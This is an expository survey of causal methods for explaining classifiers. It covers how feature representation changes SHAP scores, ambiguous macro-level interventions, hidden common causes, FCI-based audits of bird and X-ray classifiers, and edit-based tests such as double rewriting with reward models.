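Even when a table has clearly named columns, analysts choose how to represent each feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature. The researchers then grouped ages into 12 ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth place, although the model was the same. When they retrained the model on grouped ages, age moved by as much as 20 places for some people.

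The way categories are defined also affects importance scores. In a task about public health insurance, merging Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such ordinary-looking steps to hide its reliance on a protected feature. They also searched for age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible. The resulting explanations still agreed with the model's decision for at least 88% of people, so a check for agreement might not raise suspicion.

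SHAP estimates also vary randomly from run to run, so some of these changes could be noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise by repeating each explanation with different random seeds. Patel used a random forest trained on US census data and explained its predictions for 120 people, with ages grouped in six ways. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than the noise in all six cases, and LIME's in two. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age without a change in the predicted class. But the feature ranking barely changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979.

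Large drops in rank may therefore be uncommon when the model stays fixed, but Patel tested only one model and one feature, and the two studies used different data and models.

Patel's explanation for the changes is that grouping ages before they reach a fixed model gives exactly the same SHAP values as explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. With three ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 gets an age of 29.2. The model can no longer respond to the difference between a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old, so age gets no credit for it. An auditor should therefore ask for an explanation based on the values the model receives in use. Rounded ages are the right choice if the deployed program rounds ages itself; otherwise, the explanation describes a program that isn't in use.

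### Ambiguous interventions

An analyst can set an age by entering a number, but setting a macro-level feature means changing many inputs at once, and there are usually several ways to do this. Consider an image with two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and the model f = 10·x₁, where x₁ is the left pixel. The macro-level feature is the number of white pixels. Setting this number to one gives an output of 10 if the left pixel is white and 0 if the right pixel is white. The value function for "one white pixel" is therefore undefined until the analyst specifies which pixel is white.

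In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines describe the same problem with cholesterol. In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of the two is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
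| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

The probability of heart disease in the whole population is about 0.48. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on whether the treatment produces high HDL or high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal this ambiguity, because it would test only one particular diet or drug, and a trial of another could find the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, report that this happened in real experiments, where some diets that raised total cholesterol appeared to increase heart disease and others to reduce it.

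Observational data don't determine the effect of changing the total either. Among people whose total is already medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.61. This figure averages 0.1 and 0.8 in the proportions found in the population, and neither treatment would produce it. An analyst who estimates the effect of a macro-level feature by averaging over the images that have it also mistakes a conditional expectation for an effect. If 90% of the images with one white pixel have it on the left, she would get an expected output of 9, which would change with a different collection of images.

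Spirtes and Scheines consider several honest answers. An analyst can report the whole range (0.1 or 0.8), assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the intervention, or reply "can't tell". Reporting only one possible result without mentioning the others would be misleading.

An intervention on a macro-level feature can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that the probability of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol: 0.1 for low, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high. Every way of setting the total to medium then gives 0.3. But HDL also causes another disease, and the effect of total cholesterol on that disease is still ambiguous. Similarly, the number of white pixels has a definite effect on the model 10·(x₁ + x₂), but not on 10·x₁.

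### Images with the same effect

One way to avoid ambiguity is to build the macro-level feature from the effects themselves. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, do this for the behaviour T of somebody who looks at an image. They group images in two ways:

- Two images are in the same **observational class** if T is equally likely after seeing either of them in the data, that is, if P(T | image) is the same.
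- Two images are in the same **causal class** if T is equally likely after an experimenter changes the picture to either of them.

In their example, a horizontal bar in the image makes T more likely. A hidden variable also makes T more likely and adds a vertical bar to the image. Both bars therefore help predict T, which gives four observational classes: no bar, either bar alone, and both. Drawing a vertical bar on the image doesn't change the hidden variable or T, so there are only two causal classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. The presence of a horizontal bar is the "visual cause" of T.

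Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in rare cases, each observational class lies entirely inside one causal class. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class. The researchers also trained a program to add or remove the visual cause while changing the image as little as possible. At first, about 40% of its edits failed to change the behaviour as intended. After 20 rounds of experiments, about 6% failed, and the program had learned to ignore the vertical bar.

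This approach is less helpful for explaining a classifier. Sani and colleagues note that the two kinds of class are the same when the target is a model's output, because the pixels completely determine the output. Each class then consists of all the images with the same output. For a bird classifier, the visual cause of the output "oriole" is only that the image belongs to the set the classifier labels "oriole". The smallest edit that changes the label may alter scattered pixels that don't correspond to any property an ornithologist would recognise.

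### Features tied by definition

Chalupka and colleagues stress that pixels constitute the features of an image rather than cause them, just as atoms constitute a table. You can't change the shape of a wing in a photograph without changing pixels, so a feature list that contains both the wing's shape and its pixels can't treat them as separate causes.

The same problem arises in ordinary tables, such as the earlier one with population, GDP and GDP per person. Suppose a country has 10 million people and a GDP of 400 billion euros, or 40,000 euros per person. An analyst wants to know how a model's prediction would change if GDP per person were 50,000 euros. GDP could rise to 500 billion or the population could fall to 8 million, and a model of energy demand would probably give different predictions in the two cases. Changing only GDP per person would create an impossible record.

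*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to handle such features. The analyst adds a list of constraints, such as total cholesterol = LDL + HDL + VLDL, and the model allows only combinations of values that satisfy them. An ordinary intervention can then leave the model with no solution. Suppose the weather sets the temperature to 35°C. If we set the temperature in Fahrenheit to 104 (40°C), the equation for Celsius still gives 35, which contradicts the conversion formula.

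The remedy is to disconnect a variable from its usual equation, so that only the constraints determine its value. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, Celsius becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. If we set the country's GDP per person to 50,000, disconnecting only GDP gives a GDP of 500 billion, and disconnecting only population gives a population of 8 million. If we disconnect both, many combinations satisfy the constraint and the intervention is ambiguous. We have to choose what to disconnect, because the definition of GDP per person doesn't determine how the country would reach 50,000.

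Dropping a redundant feature before calculating attributions is often simpler. Patel, for instance, removed a column that recorded education as a number because another column already recorded it as a category. Keeping both would have split the credit for education between them. According to Sani and colleagues, features that determine one another also cause problems for most algorithms that learn a causal graph from data.

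### When a macro-level feature can be set

The theory of causal abstraction gives general conditions under which a simple macro-level model agrees with a detailed one. In the version by Rubenstein and colleagues, the analyst specifies three things: the allowed interventions on the micro-level variables X, a function τ that calculates the macro-level variables from them, and a rule ω that translates each allowed intervention into a macro-level one. The macro-level model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

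distribution of τ(X) after do(i) = distribution in the macro-level model after do(ω(i))

Intervening on the details and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. The two levels must also agree when nobody intervenes. Every macro-level intervention must correspond to at least one allowed micro-level intervention, and if one intervention extends another, the translation of the extended one must not undo the translation of the original. Temperature and pressure are the standard example of good macro-level variables, because we can predict what happens when we heat a gas without tracking its molecules.

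Total cholesterol fails the test when both treatments are allowed. Both translate into "set the total to medium", but they lead to different probabilities of heart disease, and the macro-level model can have only one probability for that intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for some sets of interventions, no causal model with only total cholesterol and heart disease is valid, whichever way the arrow points.

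For a classifier, these requirements come down to three conditions on a macro-level feature:

1. The analyst has specified which edits to the input count as setting the feature.
2. The edits leave the other listed features as they were, or change them only as the macro-level model predicts.
3. All the edits that give the feature the same value, with the other features set in the same way, lead to the same output or the same distribution of outputs.

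Chalupka and colleagues build the second condition into their definition of an intervention on an image. They acknowledge that this condition is sometimes impossible to meet, for example when average brightness and the presence of a shape depend on the same pixels. The same problem may arise with a bird's wing, since narrowing it leaves less room for its pattern.

The third condition can depend on which edits are allowed. For the model 10·x₁, the number of white pixels fails this condition if the analyst may whiten either pixel first. The number meets the condition if her image editor always whitens the left pixel first, because 0, 1 and 2 white pixels then give outputs of 0, 10 and 10. An attribution based on these edits would be well defined, but it would describe brightness as this editor changes it, and another editor could give a different result.

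Real classifiers will rarely meet the third condition exactly. An analyst can see how badly it fails by making a wing pointed in several ways and comparing the classifier's outputs. If the outputs differ widely, an unlisted feature such as the lighting may have changed along with the wing, or "pointed" may cover several shapes that the classifier treats differently. In the second case, it makes sense to split the feature, as in the cholesterol example, where LDL and HDL need separate measurements. Researchers can also test whether a macro-level model matches a network's internal states, as Stanford AI Lab describes.

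## Why macro-level features bring in hidden common causes

An analyst may know exactly which edits would make a wing pointed but be unable to make them because she has only photographs, annotations such as "pointed wings", and the classifier's output for each photograph. Sani and colleagues argue that existing causal attribution methods can give badly wrong results with such data, because they assume that no hidden common cause links the features to the output.

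The assumption is true for pixels because the recorded pixels completely determine the output. Lighting influences thousands of pixels at once, but it affects the output only through them. Janzing and colleagues derived marginal removal for this situation. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, likewise note that confounding does not arise for most explanations of single images.

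A list of macro-level features is different because a person chooses it. Someone who doesn't know that lighting affects the classifier has no reason to record it. The omission does no harm if lighting is unrelated to the listed features, but it distorts their attributions if they share a cause with lighting or are themselves affected by it. For example, strong light makes the markings on a wing easier to see. Even an omitted feature that influences nothing else on the list can cause trouble. If the list includes the wing's shape but not the beak's, this path stays open:

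wing shape ← species → beak shape → pixels → output

Adding the true species to the list would block this path. It would not help with the lighting, which influences the markings directly.

### A feature that only looks important

Suppose a classifier's score for "gull" is Ŷ = 10·U, where U is the unrecorded brightness of the photograph. Annotators recorded T, a measure of how distinct the wing markings look, which the classifier ignores. Both variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because bright light makes the markings look more distinct.

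The analyst can't enter T into f, which accepts only pixels, so she regresses the score on T. The slope is

Cov(T, Ŷ) / Var(T) = 10 · 0.8 / 1 = 8

The true effect is 0. If somebody redrew the markings without changing the brightness, the score would stay the same.

An omitted feature can also hide an effect or reverse its sign. If the score were τ·T + 10·U, the slope would be τ + 8. Markings that lowered the score by 8 points per unit would appear to have no effect, and markings that lowered it by 3 would appear to raise it by 5.

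Partial dependence, ICE curves and Shapley values don't avoid this problem. They all need a function to evaluate, and the analyst has only the estimated relation 8·T in place of f. Each method then loses an assumption that was safe for raw inputs:

- For partial dependence, the other features must block every back-door path. The other pixels always do this, but the other listed features may not. Here there are none, so the curve rises by 8 per unit.
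- ICE curves hold a case's other inputs fixed. A curve based on 8·T instead shows the average score of other photographs, which differ in brightness as well as in their markings. Editing the photograph itself would give a flat line.
- Marginal Shapley values assume that setting one input leaves everything else that f receives unchanged. But photographs with T = 1 have an average brightness of 0.8, and the estimated relation includes the effect of that brightness. T gets 8 points when it should get 0.
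- Causal Shapley values can allow for hidden common causes among the features, as long as the output is a known function of those features. When lighting is missing from the list, a hidden cause also links T to the output, and T again gets 8 points.

Goyal and colleagues produced a false positive of this kind with a network trained to distinguish vertical bars from horizontal ones. In their data, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the network's output, so colour had no effect. But TCAV, a method that scores concepts using a network's internal activations, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. Comparing average outputs for green and red bars would also wrongly suggest an effect. If half the bars are vertical and the network classifies every bar correctly, with vertical coded as 1 and horizontal as 0, the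 average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. Comparing only bars with the same orientation would remove this difference, but the analyst has to know that orientation matters.

### A worked example with three features

Sani and colleagues illustrate their argument with three macro-level features. The real label Y influences all three, and Z₂ and Z₃ also influence Z₁. The output is

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

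They calculate the Shapley value of Z₁ by the method of Janzing and colleagues, first with all three features on the list and then without Z₃:

complete list: ½μ₀(z₁E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃] + z₁z₃ − z₃E[Z₁]) + μ₁(z₁ − E[Z₁])

without Z₃: (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁)

For example, let μ₀ = 2, let Z₁ and Z₃ have means of 0 and a covariance of 0.5, and let z₁ = 0. Because Z₁ and Z₃ tend to be high or low together, the term 2·Z₁Z₃ adds 2 · 0.5 = 1 to the average output. Fixing Z₁ at 0 removes that 1. If Z₃ is already fixed, the term already averages 0, so fixing Z₁ doesn't change the average.

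| Features already kept | Weight | Contribution of Z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | −1 |
| Z₂ | 1/6 | −1 |
| Z₃ | 1/6 | 0 |
| Z₂ and Z₃ | 1/3 | 0 |

The weighted sum is −0.5, but the formula gives 0 if Z₃ is left off the list. Sani and colleagues conclude that hidden common causes can make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

The example is weaker than it looks, because even with a complete list, a feature that matters can get an attribution of 0 in a single case, as income does for a loan applicant with an average income. If μ₀ = 0, the correct attribution is μ₁(z₁ − E[Z₁]), which is 0 whenever z₁ = E[Z₁], however large μ₁ is.

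The formula for the incomplete list also contains z₃, the actual value of the omitted feature, because the calculation averages over Z₁ and Z₂ but holds Z₃ fixed inside the model. An analyst who never recorded Z₃ couldn't hold it fixed using annotations alone. She could do so by editing the photograph without changing Z₃, but she would then be correctly measuring a different quantity, the contribution of Z₁ when Z₃ already has its actual value.

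Even the value of −0.5 is correct only as a marginal Shapley value, because the calculation ignores the arrow from Z₃ to Z₁. Suppose this arrow accounts for the whole covariance, Z₃ has a variance of 1, and z₃ = 1. Setting Z₃ to 1 then raises the average of Z₁ to 0.5 and the product term to 1, so fixing Z₁ at 0 afterwards lowers the output by 1 instead of leaving it unchanged. The causal Shapley value of Z₁ is then −1.

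We can repair the example by calculating what an analyst without Z₃ would get. Let μ₁ = 0, let Z₂ be unrelated to the other two features, and let Z₁ and Z₃ be normally distributed with variance 1. Among photographs with Z₁ = z, the average of Z₃ is 0.5z, so the product term averages 2 · z · 0.5z = z². If we instead set Z₁ to z, the average of Z₃ stays at 0, so the product term also averages 0.

| z₁ | Average product term in photographs with this value | Average after setting Z₁ | Estimated attribution | Correct attribution |
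|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Both attributions are for a list that contains only Z₁ and Z₂, and both are differences from the average of 1. At z₁ = 0, the case in the original example, the hidden common cause introduces no error. At z₁ = 1 the analyst finds no contribution when the correct value is −1, and at z₁ = 2 she gets the wrong sign. Sani and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, although their own calculation doesn't establish it.

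### Recording more features

If the annotators add brightness to their list of features, a regression of the score on T and U gives coefficients of 0 and 10, and the false positive disappears. But there is usually no way to tell when a list is complete. Zhao and Hastie observe that people who collect data for a prediction task usually neglect back-door paths.

A longer list of recorded features also makes it harder to find comparable cases. To estimate the effect of T, an analyst needs photographs that differ in T but agree on everything else she has recorded. Recording the pixels themselves would remove all confounding, but photographs with the same pixels also have the same markings, so she would have nothing to compare. Goyal and colleagues give a related reason not to hold the pixels constant, which is that the pixels are effects of the macro-level features.

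Researchers who study how people respond to texts have the same difficulty, with a reader in place of the classifier. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, estimated how single properties of Amazon reviews, such as internet slang, affect the number of "helpful" votes. They simulated the votes from ten properties, so they knew the true effects. As they included more of the other properties in the analysis, from two up to nine, the estimates came closer to the truth, even though comparable reviews became scarcer.

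But a more detailed description of the text isn't always better. The same researchers compared two weight-loss drugs using Reddit posts, which they represented as embeddings. These are long lists of numbers produced by a language model. Shortening two of the embeddings to 200 numbers moved the estimates into the range found in a clinical trial, though none of the estimates was precise enough to rule out an effect of zero.

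*A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious failure in a study of how readers react to intellectual humility in political arguments. The study used 100 created datasets in which respectfulness was a common cause of humility and the readers' reaction. Adjusting for simple word counts usually recovered the true effect, but two methods based on language models did not. One consistently found no effect. The paper concludes that this method's representation of the text encoded humility itself, so humble and arrogant texts were no longer comparable. In every dataset, the other method estimated that at least one text had a probability of exactly 0 or 1 of being humble, which makes the standard calculation impossible.

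### Using a graph with known hidden causes

Another reply is that do-Shapley values already allow for hidden common causes. Parafita and colleagues work through an example in which two features share a hidden cause with an unknown distribution, but they take the graph as given, including the position of the hidden cause. Sani and colleagues call the approach promising but point out that nobody knows the correct graph in the situation they consider.

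A correct graph may not be enough either, as Heskes and colleagues acknowledge. In the lighting example, suppose the analyst suspects that brightness influences both T and the score, but doesn't know whether the markings also matter. At least two processes fit her data:

- Ŷ = 10·U, where U has a correlation of 0.8 with T.
- Ŷ = 8·T + 6·W, where W is an unrecorded feature that has nothing to do with T.

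In both processes, the score has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 8 with T. If the variables are normally distributed, the recorded data look the same. Redrawing the markings doesn't affect the score in one process but changes it by 8 points per unit in the other.

A recorded mediator can sometimes solve this, as occupation did for education and income. The pixels are a recorded mediator between the markings and the score, but they don't help because lighting influences them too. An analyst can still find out in advance that the effect is not identifiable. Witter and colleagues designed their feature-by-feature check partly so that people would know, before starting a do-Shapley calculation, whether it can be completed.

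### Bounding the error

If the analyst can't remove the error, she may be able to limit its size. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound that depends on how strong the omitted features could be. In the simplest version, the difference between the estimated slope and the true one is at most

√( R²_Y · R²_T / (1 − R²_T) ) · S

R²_T is the share of the variation in T that the omitted features explain after accounting for the recorded ones. R²_Y is the share of the regression's residual variation in the output that the omitted features explain. S is the standard deviation of that residual divided by the standard deviation of the part of T that the recorded features don't explain.

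In the lighting example, the regression on T leaves a variance of 100 − 64 = 36, so S = 6. Brightness explains 64% of the variation in T and all the remaining variation in the score. The bound is √(0.64/0.36) · 6 = 8, so the true slope lies between 0 and 16. It is 0, the lower end of this range. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that for normally distributed data like these, nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

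The analyst doesn't know these percentages, but she can work backwards from the slope. To account for the whole slope of 8, an omitted feature would have to explain at least 64% of the variation in T. If she thinks no omitted feature could explain more than 20%, the error is at most √(0.2/0.8) · 6 = 3, and she will conclude that the true slope lies between 5 and 11. That conclusion would be wrong because the lighting explains more than 20% of the variation in T.

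Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest comparing the omitted features with recorded ones. Lin and colleagues did this for the Reddit posts by deleting information they knew was relevant, such as the name of the drug and the person's weight. The lower bound on the estimated effect shrank but stayed positive, so an omitted feature would have to matter more than the deleted information to reverse the sign. The comparison is reassuring only if the annotators didn't miss the most important feature.

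The bound also applies to an average effect, not to the attribution for a single photograph. Chernozhukov and colleagues' theory covers averages under an intervention, so an analyst with categorical features could in principle bound v(S) for each feature set S and combine the bounds, though the resulting range could be very wide.

### Changing the feature itself

The strongest reply is to change the feature itself instead of relying on observed associations. This is easier with a classifier than with people, because an analyst can run f on the same photograph before and after an edit. In the lighting example, she would redraw the markings in each photograph, keep the brightness fixed and find that the score never changes. She could do this without knowing that brightness matters, as long as her edits didn't alter it.

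Sani and colleagues describe two such tests. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues compared images of the same skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting significantly affected how likely a commercial classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. In the other test, users found that a Google image-labelling tool gave the label "gun" to a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand. The label changed to "monocular" after a crude edit made the skin light beige. Sani and colleagues treat this single edit as suggestive evidence that skin colour affected the label.

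Drawing whole photographs at random is not enough to isolate the effect of one feature. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, explain the same problem for experiments with texts. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a negative or a positive campaign advertisement, but the negative advertisements may also contain more about policy. The comparison isolates the effect of negativity only if such unmeasured properties have no effect or are unrelated to negativity. Among 29 survey experiments published in two political science journals between 2015 and 2019, 66% had designs in which an unmeasured property could distort the result, and 97% used only one text for each condition. An experiment with one text per condition can't show whether the effect would be the same in other texts, and testing one edited photograph has the same limitation.

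Tierney and colleagues addressed both problems by having people edit many texts. One group wrote political arguments, and another rewrote them to change how humble they were while keeping everything else the same. Readers gave 6,994 ratings of 1,830 texts. They found the humble arguments less aggressive, but also less informative and less persuasive. Anyone can compare the two versions of a text to check whether the editor changed something else.

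An analyst might use a generative model to edit photographs, as Goyal and colleagues did. But a model trained on the same data can learn the same associations. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, the model may also add a car when asked to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues expected their generated images to reduce confounding but probably not remove it, so they compared the results with those from exact edits where such edits were possible.

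An auditor who has access only to stored photographs, annotations and outputs can't edit anything. Sani and colleagues designed their method for such data. It doesn't assume the list of features is complete, and it looks for patterns of association that reveal a hidden common cause.

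## Explaining a model through macro-level features

An analyst's access to a model determines how she can study the effect of wing shape or lung fluid on its output. An outside auditor may have only stored photographs, annotations and predictions. Someone who can submit new photographs can edit them and compare the outputs. A developer can also change the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

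### Using only annotations and predictions

For stored data, Sani and colleagues apply causal discovery to a table with one row for each image, containing the annotated features and the model's output Ŷ. They use FCI (Fast Causal Inference) because, unlike the PC algorithm, it allows for hidden common causes. Like PC, FCI starts by connecting every pair of variables and removing the connections that tests of independence rule out. It then uses the pattern of removed connections to work out what the remaining ones could mean. Its rules for this step are more complex than PC's because a hidden common cause may explain a connection.

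The result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which shows what all the causal graphs compatible with the data have in common. The analyst adds one rule, that Ŷ causes none of the features, because a classifier's output can't change the bird in the photograph. An edge between a feature Z and the output then has one of three forms:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the output. |
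| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause of the output, but a hidden common cause links them. |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z may be a cause of the output, but a hidden common cause could also explain the association. |

In the lighting example, a classifier's "gull" score depended only on brightness, but in a regression, distinct wing markings appeared to raise it by 8 points per unit. Given only the markings and the score, FCI returns o→, which is correct but not very informative.

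A third variable can help determine whether the markings influence the score. Suppose the annotators also record the bird's age, which affects how distinct its markings are, and age is unrelated to the score. If the markings influenced the score, age would influence it too, through the markings. FCI therefore draws ↔ between the markings and the score.

FCI needs different evidence to draw a definite arrow. Suppose age and sex are unrelated to each other, both influence the markings, and both are associated with the score, but not among birds with equally distinct markings. If a hidden common cause linked the markings to the score, the markings would be a collider, and comparing only birds with equally distinct markings would create an association between age and the score. There is no such association, so FCI draws an arrow from the markings to the score.

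These inferences assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only because of the structure of the graph. If markings raised the score directly and lowered it by the same amount through another feature, FCI could miss both effects. The statistical tests must also detect weak associations, which takes many images.

### Shapes, birds and X-rays

In the 2025 version of their paper, Sani and colleagues tested the method on simulated images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. The true label makes both kinds of bar more likely, and a vertical bar also makes a horizontal bar more likely. Horizontal bars and circles make triangles more likely.

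The classifier has two stages. A neural network detects the shapes, and a logistic regression, trained on 20,000 images, predicts the label from the detections. It was right for 77.89% of the images. Its intercept is −1.83 and its coefficients are 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar, 0.09 for a circle and 0.07 for a triangle. It assigns the label when the intercept plus the coefficients of the detected shapes is above zero, which happens only if both bars are detected. Circles and triangles therefore never change the predicted label.

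The researchers then left horizontal bars off the feature list. Triangles were still associated with the output, because horizontal bars affect both. FCI correctly returned triangle ↔ Ŷ, and it marked vertical bars as a possible cause. The ↔ edge indicated that the list was missing something that affects the output.

Including circles on the list made this possible, because they influence triangles but are unrelated to the output, like age in the lighting example. Without them, FCI could only have returned o→ for triangles. The simulation shows that the method can expose a false positive, but it used a single graph, a large sample and a network that detected the shapes almost perfectly.

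The other two experiments used real photographs and X-rays:

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538, in nine groups of species | 240, half of them with pneumonia |
| Accuracy on test images | 86.57% | 74.55% |
| Annotated features | 26 | 7 |
| Resamples | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid) |

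Sani and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images with replacement and ran FCI on each resample. A feature's stability is the share of runs in which it had a → or o→ edge to the output. Wing colour was much less stable than wing shape, and a pixel map can't show this difference. The researchers found it reassuring that the three stable X-ray findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

However, nobody knows which features these networks use, so the results can't be checked against a known answer. Agreement with ornithologists or doctors is weak evidence, because a network can rely on something they would consider irrelevant, and audits are meant to find such cases. The stability score also counts → and o→ equally, so a feature with no effect on the output could score highly if the two share a hidden cause that no other listed feature reveals. Conversely, a feature without an edge to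 the output may still affect it through another listed feature.

The X-ray data have a more specific problem. The researchers chose the 120 control images at random from those whose radiology reports had "no findings". Every control therefore has a 0 for all seven features, and any image with a finding must be a pneumonia case. Suppose 30 of the pneumonia patients also have a nodule, and the network recognises pneumonia perfectly from something unrelated to nodules. It would predict pneumonia for all 30 images with a nodule, but for only 90 of the other 210 (43%). This association between nodules and the network's predictions would come from how the researchers selected the images.

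FCI is meant to handle such associations, but the selection also makes that harder. If the network recognises pneumonia by some unlisted sign, every finding that occurs at all is associated with its output. No finding can then serve the purpose that circles served in the simulation. Given enough images, even irrelevant findings would keep an o→ edge. With only 240 images, a rare finding such as a nodule may lose its edge because the tests can't detect the association. The experiment therefore can't establish that the network uses effusion and ignores nodules.

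Even when it works, the method identifies causes without measuring how much they matter, so it doesn't produce attributions. Sani and colleagues add that sometimes the method can't identify any definite cause from the data, and the analyst learns only that her features and assumptions were not enough. Merging similar annotations can help. With too many attributes, some combinations rarely or never occur, so Sani and colleagues reduced 312 yes/no attributes of the birds to 26 features.

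### Editing images

An analyst who can run the model on new inputs can measure effects directly. The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced, compares the average output after setting a concept C to two different values:

effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The individual version compares the outputs for a single image before and after the change.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the patient's skin with a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. They gave all three sets to a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe.

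| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles classified as melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The lesions were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the increase. The researchers suggest that markings were common in the melanoma images used for training.

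The cropped images had fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than remove the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin and anything else near the edge of the photograph. An analyst with only the marked and cropped images would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink, instead of the 41 found by comparing the marked images with the unmarked ones.

Many features can't be changed with a pen, so researchers also use generative models to edit images. In the lighting example, a generator that has learned to associate distinct markings with bright photographs might add 0.8 units of brightness for each unit of distinctness. The score would then rise by 8 points, the same error as in the regression. The analyst can detect this by measuring brightness before and after the edit, but only if she thinks to check it.

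### Rewriting text twice

Language models make it easy to edit text, but they also change things they were told to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, and found that it also corrected typos.

One proposed method rewrites each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. The analyst then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

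To test this, the researchers added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. A reward model should dislike typos but not care about the first letter. One review received these scores:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0. Across the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Comparing the average scores of reviews that did and didn't begin with a vowel also became less accurate.

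In a second test, the researchers measured how the length of a review affected a sentiment classifier. They selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate became more and more negative. In both tests, the true effect is expected to be zero because of what the attribute is, but it was not measured.

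Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right average effect under two conditions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. For example, a generator that brightens every photograph it edits would meet the first condition, because both edited versions would be equally bright. If it instead brightened a photograph when sharpening the markings and darkened it when blurring them, the two versions would differ in brightness, and a second edit wouldn't remove the error.

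For several leading reward models, a simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects of length than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

Edits can also test a language model's account of its own reasoning. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a second language model identifies the concepts in a question and writes versions of the question with one concept changed. The researchers estimate how each change affects the tested model's answers, then compare these effects with how often its explanations mention the concept as an influence.

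### Testing edits against a known causal process

It is hard to know whether an edited text is what would have existed if the concept had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating its own texts. It defines a causal graph and equations for concepts such as a job applicant's gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the concept values, a template and a few facts about the imaginary applicant.

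To create a counterfactual, one concept is changed and every concept that depends on it is recalculated. If gender influences education in the graph, for example, changing an applicant's gender may also change their education. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the updated concepts, using the same template and author. Random word choice is turned off, so the same instructions should produce the same text. The reference effect is the difference between the outputs of the model being explained for the original and new texts.

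The benchmark has three tasks: assessing job applicants, diagnosing diseases from forum posts, and predicting workplace violence against nurses. Toker and colleagues explained five models with several methods and averaged the results. The error is the distance between a method's estimated effects and the reference effects. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect on the probability of a class.

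| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
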